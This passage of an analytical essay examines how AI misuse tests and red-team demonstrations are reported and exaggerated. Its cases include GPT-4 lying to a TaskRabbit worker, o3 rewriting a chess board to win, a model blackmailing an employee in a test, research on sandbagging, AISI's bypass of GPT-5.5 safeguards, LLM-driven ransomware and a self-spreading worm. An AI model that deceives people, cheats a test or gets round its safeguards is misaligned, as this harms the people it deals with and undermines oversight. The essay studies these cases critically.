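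Newer documents mostly don't fill this gap. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes another draft, released in January 2026, that includes a section on analysing and reporting results. The draft covers only automated benchmarks, and guidelines for other kinds of test are still to come. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft but leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. It does advise evaluators who adjust their prompts or settings between runs to record each change, the reason for it and its effect, which red-teamers could also do.

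A third NIST draft, on public documentation for AI, appeared in July 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST explains there that the draft's requirements bind only those who claim to meet them.

The June 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic does well on the items in the list that other reports often leave vague. Xiao and colleagues state a narrow claim and a strict success criterion, name the models, and say that they turned off the public models' safeguards. They also disclose help that a less careful team might have omitted, such as the head start the models got in the Firefox tests.

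Anthropic's headline results count flaws rather than attempts. To calculate a success rate or a cost, a reader also needs the number of attempts and the budget for each flaw. Because Anthropic was testing its own models, a reader who distrusts the company would also want an outsider to have read the transcripts.

### Details that would help an offender

Most of the list is safe to publish, because an offender learns nothing useful from the number of attempts, the budget or the model's version. The risk comes from publishing the prompts, the working attack and the route through the network, which another researcher would also need to repeat the test. The idea alone can be dangerous if it draws attention to a misuse that offenders hadn't considered.

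NIST asks for methods "in enough detail to reproduce" an evaluation, but also tells developers to withhold anything that would endanger the public or make the safeguards useless. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires evaluations to be reproducible.

McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer withholding sensitive details give them to an independent party to check, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in its report. A developer that does this loses no marks for leaving the details out. They also show how to redact a sample question so that readers can still see its format, its difficulty compared with the rest of the test and the length of a good answer.

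A statement about outside review is useful only if it answers specific questions. "An independent institute reviewed our evaluation" could mean that someone only spent an afternoon looking at slides. For the disputed GPT-4 experiment, an outsider with the transcripts could have said in two sentences whether the agent opened a page containing instructions for the attack and whether anyone helped it. That would have settled much of the argument with Rohlf, and Fang and colleagues could still have kept their prompts private.

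Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for test plans. National AI institutes would keep a secure register where researchers file their methods before collecting data, and independent reviewers would check them. Readers would then know that the testers hadn't changed the success criterion afterwards, even if the plan stayed confidential.

### Acting before the risk is known

A developer with a confirmed success has to decide what to do, usually without knowing how much the risk has risen. It may not need to know. Call the chance that the misuse will happen *p*, the harm it would do *L*, the share of that harm a safeguard would prevent *r*, and the safeguard's cost *C*. The safeguard is worth having if

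> *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a filter costs $50 million, including the inconvenience to honest users whose requests it blocks, and would prevent half the harm. If the misuse would do $100 billion of damage, the filter is worth having whenever *p* is above 0.1%. If the damage would be only $200 million, *p* has to be above 50%.

The developer can't tell from one success whether *p* is 0.2% or 5%. That doesn't matter in the first case, where either figure justifies the filter, but in the second case neither does, and the developer would need much better evidence before acting.

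The same success does not support a company's claim that its model has doubled the risk of an attack. That claim requires estimates of how many people will try, how often they would succeed with the model, and how often they would succeed without it, and a demonstration provides none of these. The company can still be right to add a safeguard because of the demonstration.

If *L* is large enough, this formula justifies a filter against even a far-fetched misuse, with no demonstration needed. But a developer that filtered every imaginable catastrophe would end up with a product that refuses to discuss chemistry. A demonstration helps the developer choose which misuses deserve a safeguard, because it removes the best reason for thinking *p* is close to zero, which is that the model can't do the task. NIST similarly recommends that developers consider a larger margin of safety for risks that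 are more severe or less certain.

Anthropic acted on this kind of reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It said it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the threshold at which its policy required these safeguards, though it had not concluded that the model had done so. The safeguards included filters for a narrow range of weapons-related requests and tighter security around the model, and the company could relax them if later tests were reassuring.

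Part of the evidence was Anthropic's own small trial with novices. McCaslin and colleagues say such trials can be very informative, but less so if outsiders can't examine the methods.

 

OpenAI faced a similar decision over GPT-6 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reports that on 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI classed the model as Critical in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and began a limited release two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

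Astra's precautions started inside the company, because a filter on a public product doesn't restrict staff or agents in training. Starting there made sense a few weeks after OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The precautions also had a drawback, since people who defend networks could use the same capabilities. OpenAI's later classification suggests that the August warning was reasonable, but one case doesn't show how often such warnings are right.

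A developer may say it "cannot rule out" a danger because the model did alarmingly well, or because the tests had become too easy to distinguish a dangerous model from a merely good one. Readers can tell which only if the developer says what result would have ruled the danger out. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks a laboratory skill, while a higher score is only a reason for further testing. If no score would have reassured the developer, the test could not have affected its decision.

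### When the testers fail

Developers also have to decide what to do when no tester succeeds. If expert testers fail, developers may be too quick to conclude that offenders will fail too.

Google DeepMind worded its own negative results more carefully. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues wrote that they had found no evidence of strong dangerous capabilities in the Gemini models they tested, and they flagged early warning signs. That is a statement about what a particular search turned up. To get from there to a prediction about offenders, somebody has to add several assumptions, which Barnett and Thiergart want developers to declare and defend. For the simulated break-in, they would include:

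- The testers got at least as much out of the model as a criminal group would.
- The simulated network was no harder to rob than a real one.
- The group has no easier way to use the model, such as tricking an employee.
- The testers made enough attempts to notice a low success rate.
- The model was not holding back.
- Nothing that appears after the release will make the model much more useful to the group.

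A developer can often defend the first assumption for a small criminal group but not for a foreign intelligence service. If evaluators had less time or money than an offender would, NIST tells them to allow for the difference when they interpret a failure. The last assumption gets weaker over time, as people find new ways to improve a model and get around its safeguards. It is weakest for models anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them.

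There is some evidence that models can deliberately hold back, which is called sandbagging, but it is easy to exaggerate. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, discuss a well-known study in which researchers told or trained models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. The study shows that a model can hide an ability, so a failed test may not mean the ability is missing. It doesn't show that models hide abilities without being told or trained to.

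Testers' failures are still useful as evidence that a model can't do something harmful. That evidence is much stronger when a well-funded team failed at an easier substitute task with the filters off than when a team failed after a week with the public product. Listing the test's assumptions lets readers see which kind of failure a developer is reporting.

### Demonstrations made to persuade

Some researchers publish demonstrations mainly to change policy. Legislators rarely have time for a long evaluation, and the model may be obsolete before a full measurement is published. The claim "In this set-up, the model did this" is true, quick to establish, and enough to refute the view that the danger is impossible.

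Critics reply that audiences forget the set-up and remember what the model did. Researchers sometimes encourage this. The 2023 class exercise on pandemics showed that chatbots would give non-scientists certain information, but the researchers predicted in their abstract that chatbots would make pandemic pathogens widely accessible. Even careful readers may lack the information to correct the impression. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, that companies often publish only terse summaries, and that these rarely include a comparison with ordinary tools.

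Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make the most developed version of this criticism. They compare research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird." But they didn't count how often she produced meaningless combinations, so nobody could tell whether this one was more than luck. The field collapsed after Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

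Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in some AI research. In the story of GPT-4 deceiving a worker to get past a CAPTCHA, a researcher had suggested the website for hiring the worker and did the browsing for the model. In another test, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence of cheating. But the test also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and these might simply be bad moves. In a scenario where a model blackmailed an employee, the researchers had closed off other ways for it to reach its goal.

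They think researchers can keep publishing examples, but want each one to come with a count of how often the behaviour occurred and a clear description of the circumstances. They recommend control conditions, which are comparison runs without the feature that supposedly causes the behaviour. They also suggest adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree design a test together. Fang and Rohlf might have settled their dispute this way.

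Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the reply that an anecdote is good enough when the concern is a worst case. They give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call doesn't show whether the player cheated or made a mistake, so an observer has to see whether it happens again. This argument is persuasive for scheming, which is partly a claim about tendency. It is less persuasive against a plausibility demonstration, because a player who returns a very fast serve once has shown that they can, even if it took some luck. Their criticism still applies to how that one success is checked, since an unnoticed hint from a trainer would undermine a claim about ability too.

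Another reply is that AI moves too fast for slow science. Summerfield and colleagues partly concede this and accept that researchers should sometimes release preliminary results, but they think the field now favours speed too much.

They are less willing to accept that grave stakes justify a lower standard of evidence. They argue that someone who judges evidence by how frightening its implications are will drift into groupthink and damage the credibility of the whole field. They are right about the evidence, but a developer can still take precautions as long as it keeps the size of the possible harm out of its description of the result. It can report one success in 50 attempts, admit that it has no idea how much the risk has risen, and still add the filter because the possible harm is so large.

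How well a demonstration supports a policy therefore depends on the policy. Requiring developers to test new models for a certain ability can be justified with little more than evidence that some model has it. The researchers who ran the class exercise recommended something similar, outside evaluation before release, and their result was a reasonable argument for it. They also wanted developers to leave certain papers out of training data. To justify that, they would have needed evidence that the papers affected what the chatbots could do. Comparing models trained with and without the papers would have provided better evidence than a one-hour class exercise.

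## How the news reports these results, and how to read a headline

Most people who hear about a plausibility demonstration never read the testers' report. They read a headline, which has no room for the number of attempts or the state of the filters. In the invented break-in, a model with its filters off got into a simulated network in 2 of 20 attempts. Suppose the quicker success took three hours. A headline writer could change the meaning of that result in at least six ways:

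| Change of meaning | What the testers found | Invented headline |
|---|---|---|
| "Can" becomes "will" | The model can break into a network like this one | AI will break into your company |
| A simulation becomes the real world | The network was simulated and had no staff on watch | AI hacks company network |
| A model with help becomes the model alone | The model had security-testing tools and no filters | Chatbot turns hacker |
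| The best run becomes the usual one | The quicker of two successes took three hours | AI needs just three hours to rob a firm |
| The failures and the comparison disappear | 18 attempts failed, and a professional with the same tools succeeded in nine hours | AI defeats network security |
| "Was shown" becomes "is being used" | Only the testers had tried it | Hackers turn to AI |

Several of these changes often happen together, and they all make the danger look greater. Some are hard to call errors. "AI hacks company network" is reasonable shorthand for anyone who knows that such tests use simulated networks, but most readers don't know that.

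### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

In the popular version of this 2023 story, GPT-4 ran into a CAPTCHA, hired a worker through the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve it, and lied when the worker asked if it was a robot. The story comes from a short excerpt in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the document describing the model's safety tests. ARC Evals, which ran the test and later became METR, published a much fuller transcript in *The TaskRabbit example* after the excerpt drew more attention than the group had expected.

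| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Deciding to hire a person | The testers, in their instructions to the model |
| Providing a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card | The testers |
| Writing the job description and choosing a worker | GPT-4 |
| Clicking and typing on the websites | A researcher, following GPT-4's commands |
| Deciding to ask the worker for help with the login | A researcher, who replaced GPT-4's reasoning |
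| Claiming to have a vision impairment | GPT-4 |
| Logging in | Nobody |

The worker opened an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, as the job required. When GPT-4 tried to log in to the account, the site presented another CAPTCHA, and GPT-4 generated a plan to pass it to a copy of itself. The researcher replaced that plan with a statement that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then messaged the worker for help. The worker solved the CAPTCHA, but the site presented another, and the worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether "Mary" was a robot. GPT-4's written reasoning was that it shouldn't reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. The worker then sent the second solution, but it had expired by the time it reached the site, and the researcher ended the test.

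The testers gave this help deliberately to explore abilities slightly beyond the model's reach. In later work they stopped helping agents that got stuck. The episode is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 could have planned and completed the scheme alone. OpenAI's system card also reported a more important but less dramatic result, that GPT-4 had been ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources on its own.

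The evidence for the lie is better. No instruction in the published transcript tells GPT-4 to deceive the worker, although the testers had given it a false name and ARC Evals withheld part of the opening prompt. The blog post *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* argues that a fair researcher would have stopped when the model forgot that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs. That is a good objection to the popular version of the story, but the researcher's hint only sent GPT-4 back to the worker, and GPT-4 came up with the excuse itself.

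### PromptLock, the ransomware from a university

Ransomware is software that locks or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand money. On the morning of 26 August 2025, Anton Cherepanov of the Slovak security company ESET found a program that used a language model to write its code as it ran. ESET announced "the first known AI-powered ransomware" later that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU’s Work* (2025).

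ESET (2025) named the program PromptLock and wrote that it had not seen the program in actual attacks. The company thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. One clue was a Bitcoin address in the program's instructions, reportedly linked to the currency's anonymous creator, which a criminal would be unlikely to use to collect a ransom. Yet in its press release the next day, ESET called the program a potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* ran under the line "Hackers finally discover a practical use for local AI models."

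iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that researchers at New York University (NYU), not hackers, had built the program. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, without clearly marking it as research. ESET had told CyberScoop that it knew only that somebody in the United States had uploaded the file. An upload isn't evidence of an attack, because both researchers and victims use VirusTotal. On 3 September, ESET added a correction to its post.

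The NYU team's own publicity also needs careful reading. In a headline listed on its *Cybersecurity News and Insights* page, the university announced that language models "can execute complete ransomware attacks autonomously." But *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the program is already running on the victim's computer and can reach a language model over the internet. It leaves out infecting the computer, spreading to other computers, getting past security software, and negotiating and collecting the ransom. It covers only finding valuable files, stealing, encrypting or destroying them, and writing the ransom note.

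The models were fairly good at recognising sensitive files, identifying between 63% and 96% of them, depending on the type of computer. They were less reliable at encryption. The smaller of the two models tested, also the one in ESET's sample, followed the intended encryption method correctly in only one of the eight runs that locked files. Most of the mistakes were small enough for the attacker to work around, but a few could have made the encryption weak or the files unrecoverable.

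Much of the coverage repeated the team's estimate that a full run costs about $0.70, which covers only the model's share of the crime. A gang that pays someone to get into a company's network and then spends weeks negotiating would hardly notice the savings on the steps in between. The estimate matters more for small victims, whom criminals may not have thought worth an expert's time.

Lead author Md Raz told iTnews that the mix-up showed such systems were sophisticated enough to deceive security experts. A missing label seems a more likely cause of the mix-up, especially since ESET had already suspected that the code was a proof of concept.

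### The University of Toronto's worm

A computer worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to another. Most worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so fixing the flaws they rely on stops them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine. Anyone can download the model, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

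The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, ran the worm 15 times, each time for seven days on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Only 44% of its attempts to take control succeeded, but copies of the worm kept retrying the machines where earlier attempts had failed.

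Guan and colleagues state clearly that every machine had at least one flaw the researchers had planted, and that none ran active defensive software. They say the experiment tested whether the worm could adapt to realistic flaws, not whether it could find a few weak machines among many secure ones or avoid being noticed.

Guan and colleagues describe the worm as self-sustaining because it can run its model on processors it has captured. During the week-long runs, however, the model ran on a shared pool of the team's own processors, because the team didn't have enough to equip every copy of the network. In a separate test, the worm installed the model on a captured machine in 69% of 32 attempts. The team argues that the shared pool didn't increase the number of infections, though it may have sped them up. The evidence for a self-sustaining worm is therefore good, but it combines the results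 of two experiments.

The publicity described something larger than the experiment. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, the worm "can seize control of an entire network." Another university page with the same text called the threat "imminent." A New York Times article, republished as The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer 'worms' with AI* (2026), opened with a worm that could target any known flaw and quickly spread mayhem throughout the internet. The next paragraph explained that the prototype had spread across a test network.

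The word "quickly" is doubtful. Guan and colleagues note that WannaCry, a worm released in 2017, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days. Their own worm took a week to reach about 20 machines, each of which had a flaw it could exploit. The total was limited by the network's size, 33 machines, but the spread also slowed as only the difficult machines remained. The worm's advantage over WannaCry is that it can change its approach. "Any known flaw" is also too strong, since the worm's success rate ranged from 34% to 72% depending on the type of attack.

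Page (2026) covered the worm for Live Science under the headline *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, which is partly right. Patches for some of the planted flaws, including the one WannaCry used, have been available for years, and installing them would have closed those routes. But patches don't fix default passwords. Given published information about flaws that became public after the model's training, the worm also took full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with those flaws, so companies may have less time to install new patches than they are used to.

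The Hacker News (2026) kept nearly everything a reader needed. Its article gave the number of runs, called the network "deliberately vulnerable" and noted that the paper had not yet completed peer review.

### Where the exaggeration enters

Much of the strongest language about PromptLock and the worm came from the researchers, their universities and a security company, rather than from journalists. Guan and colleagues write in their abstract that self-sustaining AI threats are "no longer theoretical," and mention the missing defences only later. They also write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network. That figure appears to be 23.1 machines divided by the 31.3 flaws the worm identified. Dividing by all 33 machines gives 70%. This small mistake spread to the news. Goldman (2026) repeated the paper accurately when she reported in Fortune, in *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove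 to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares*, that the worm had exploited nearly three-quarters of a simulated network.

Research on health news suggests that this pattern is common. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the papers behind them and the news stories about them. Of the releases about animal research, 36% exaggerated what it meant for people, much as a press office might describe a simulated network as a real one. When a release did this, 86% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% when it didn't. The study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, because press officers and reporters may be tempted to exaggerate the same findings. It found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage,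 so press offices may gain nothing from exaggerating.

Exaggeration in news coverage can begin in the paper itself. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) studied press releases about 70 medical trials. They found "spin," wording that made a treatment seem more beneficial than the results justified, in 47% of the releases and in the conclusions of 40% of the papers' abstracts. Spin in the abstract was the only factor they could link to spin in the release. Scientists who object to a headline should therefore first check whether their own abstract overstated the results.

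Medical news is only a rough guide to AI news, because universities issue most press releases about medical research, whereas companies produce much of the news about AI. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) found that nearly 60% of the AI articles in six British news outlets centred on companies' products, announcements and initiatives. The study was done before chatbots became popular and didn't cover misuse tests, but companies now publish many of those tests too.

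A security company benefits when people worry about attacks, which may help explain why ESET spoke of a turning point while believing that PromptLock was a proof of concept. Developers want customers and regulators to think their models are safe, but a model that can do something frightening also sounds powerful. Guan and colleagues repeat an estimate from Anthropic, Claude's developer, when they write that Claude "autonomously performed" 80–90% of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. A reader who saw that figure in an academic paper could easily take it for an independent measurement.

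Editors still deserve some of the blame. Tom's Hardware credited hackers with PromptLock, though nothing in ESET's announcement required it to, and an editor chose to put "nightmares" in a headline. Headlines can also repeat a striking number years later without its qualifications. On 25 September 2026, a headline in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review again cited the 40,000 molecules that Urbina and colleagues' program proposed in 2022, although the team itself made and tested none of them.

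### Dismissing a result that matters

Readers who have seen a few of these stories turn out to be false alarms may start to assume that they all are. When PromptLock turned out to be NYU research rather than criminal malware, Tom's Hardware followed up with *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*. The article said that the software worked and that this was worrying, but ended by questioning whether AI hacking would turn out to be the same "AI boosterism" found elsewhere in the technology industry. Two months later, Google reported that Russian state-backed hackers had used the same technique, malware that calls a language model, in operations against Ukraine.

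People most often dismiss a demonstration because it took place in a laboratory. How much that matters depends on how the laboratory differed from the places an offender would attack. A network with no defenders is a bad model of a bank's network, but it may be a fairly good model of a small company's network that nobody has maintained for years. Guan and colleagues chose the flaws they planted from official and industry lists of weaknesses that are widespread or that attackers exploit. Their experiment shows neither that the worm could take over a bank nor that it is harmless.

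Good reporting can make this distinction briefly. Writing about AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on simulated networks, The Decoder called the model's chances against well-defended systems "an open question" but said it was clearly capable against poorly protected ones.

Sceptics are also right that testers often turn off a model's safeguards, but this objection is strong only if the safeguards are hard to get around. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request it tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, so the same method may no longer work. Still, a reader who had dismissed the test because the public product has safeguards would have been relying on ones that AISI had just bypassed.

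The need for human help is another limitation that may not last. In 2023 a researcher had to click through websites for GPT-4 because ARC Evals had not yet built a browsing tool. An agent in 2026 can do that itself. GPT-4 didn't get past the CAPTCHA alone, but that was never a good reason to think later models wouldn't.

Reports that a model failed at a task can also go out of date. Guan and colleagues write that earlier researchers had dismissed small models as too weak to be a serious threat in hacking or self-replication, but they got a small model to do much better by building software that kept it on track and supplied technical information as needed. The earlier researchers may have been right about the systems they tested, but a reader would have been wrong to take their results as a limit on small models in general. Reports about the largest models can go out of date even faster.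 When The Decoder covered GPT-5.5, no model had finished AISI's Cooling Tower network, but one had by the end of May.

Trials that find no effect are especially easy to misread as proof of safety. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was too small to rule out a meaningful benefit, so the headline "Chatbots don't help amateurs make viruses, study finds" would overstate its result. An accurate headline would be "Trial finds no clear benefit from 2025 chatbots in the lab." The date matters because the companies have since replaced those models.

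Whether it is worse to believe an exaggerated story about the worm or to dismiss it depends on what the reader has to decide. A small company that believes the story might install overdue security patches and change its default passwords, which it should do anyway, while one that dismisses it might put that work off again. A legislature should want to know much more than whether the worm worked once, because relying on the same story might lead it to ban open models over a threat that better-maintained networks could mostly resist.

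### Questions for any headline, and the Cato Networks test

Goldstein and Sastry's framework is partly meant for this purpose. CSET recommends its three stages to policymakers as a way of putting headlines about research into context. The stages separate what a system can do from how well it does it and whether anyone uses it. Most misleading headlines about misuse tests blur at least one of those differences, and a few more questions catch most of the rest:

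1. Did the system do this in a test, or are offenders using it?
2. What did the system have besides the model, including safeguards, tools, information and human help?
3. How did the test differ from a real target?
4. How many attempts failed, and is the reported time or cost typical?
5. How would an older model, ordinary software or a skilled person have done?
6. If the system failed, how hard did the testers try, and how old is the model?
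7. Who is making the claim, and what do they gain if people believe it?

In July 2026 the security company Cato Networks published a test in which an AI agent took over a simulated company network. Mittelman, Soprin and colleagues (2026) titled their write-up *The Agentic Attacker: One Objective, One Prompt, Forty Minutes, Domain Admin – Game Over*. A domain administrator controls the accounts and computers on a company's Windows network. Infosecurity Magazine soon covered the test under the headline *Single Prompt Enables ChatGPT to Execute Full Cyber-Attack Chain, Researchers Claim*.

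This was a test, and Cato doesn't claim to have caught any criminals using the system. A person did give the agent a single prompt with a high-level objective and then mostly left it alone, but Cato had already connected GPT-5.5 to hacking tools and given it structured guidance. CyberScoop's *Forget the model* adds that the agent started with a computer set up for attacks, the target's internet address and a set of low-level login details, supposedly stolen by phishing. A real criminal would have to get those login details first. It is less clear which safeguards were active. Cato describes GPT-5.5 as publicly available, but Cato belongs to an OpenAI programme for authorised security testing, so an ordinary customer might have met refusals that Cato didn't.

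Mittelman and colleagues write that success depended less on the model than on the tools, context and guidance around it, and that autonomous runs without reliable tools did much worse. Some of the coverage left this out entirely. The website nocode.tech said there had been "No human guidance" and "No pre-built scripts," which is close to the opposite of what Cato found.

The headline doesn't mention that forty minutes was the time of the fastest success. Cato tested six scenarios and mentions failed runs, but its announcement doesn't give their number, so readers can't calculate a success rate or a cost per success from it. Infosecurity Magazine explains only in the body of its article that the fast result drew on lessons from the earlier experiments. It also reports there the researchers' warnings that they had not shown the discovery of new kinds of attack, and that their results may not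 represent every company's network.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from failed runs that a model can't do something. If Cato had stopped after its failed runs, it could have announced that GPT-5.5 was unable to take over a company network, but the same model succeeded once the team improved its tools and instructions.

CyberScoop's advice to "forget the model" goes too far. Cato mostly kept the model the same and improved everything around it, so it could see how much the improvements helped but not how much a weaker model would have hurt. On AISI's simulated network, some models finished and others never did, which suggests the model still matters a great deal. Cato's announcement also has no comparison with a professional tester, who might have taken over the same network with the same tools.

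Cato Networks sells protection against attacks like this one, and in August it cited the forty-minute figure in a post promoting its product, which stops the agent in the accompanying demonstration (Cato Networks, 2026). That commercial interest is a good reason to want the number of failures before relying on the test, though it doesn't make the test wrong. Infosecurity Magazine could have used a more accurate headline of about the same length: "Given hacking tools and a stolen password, AI agent takes over test network."
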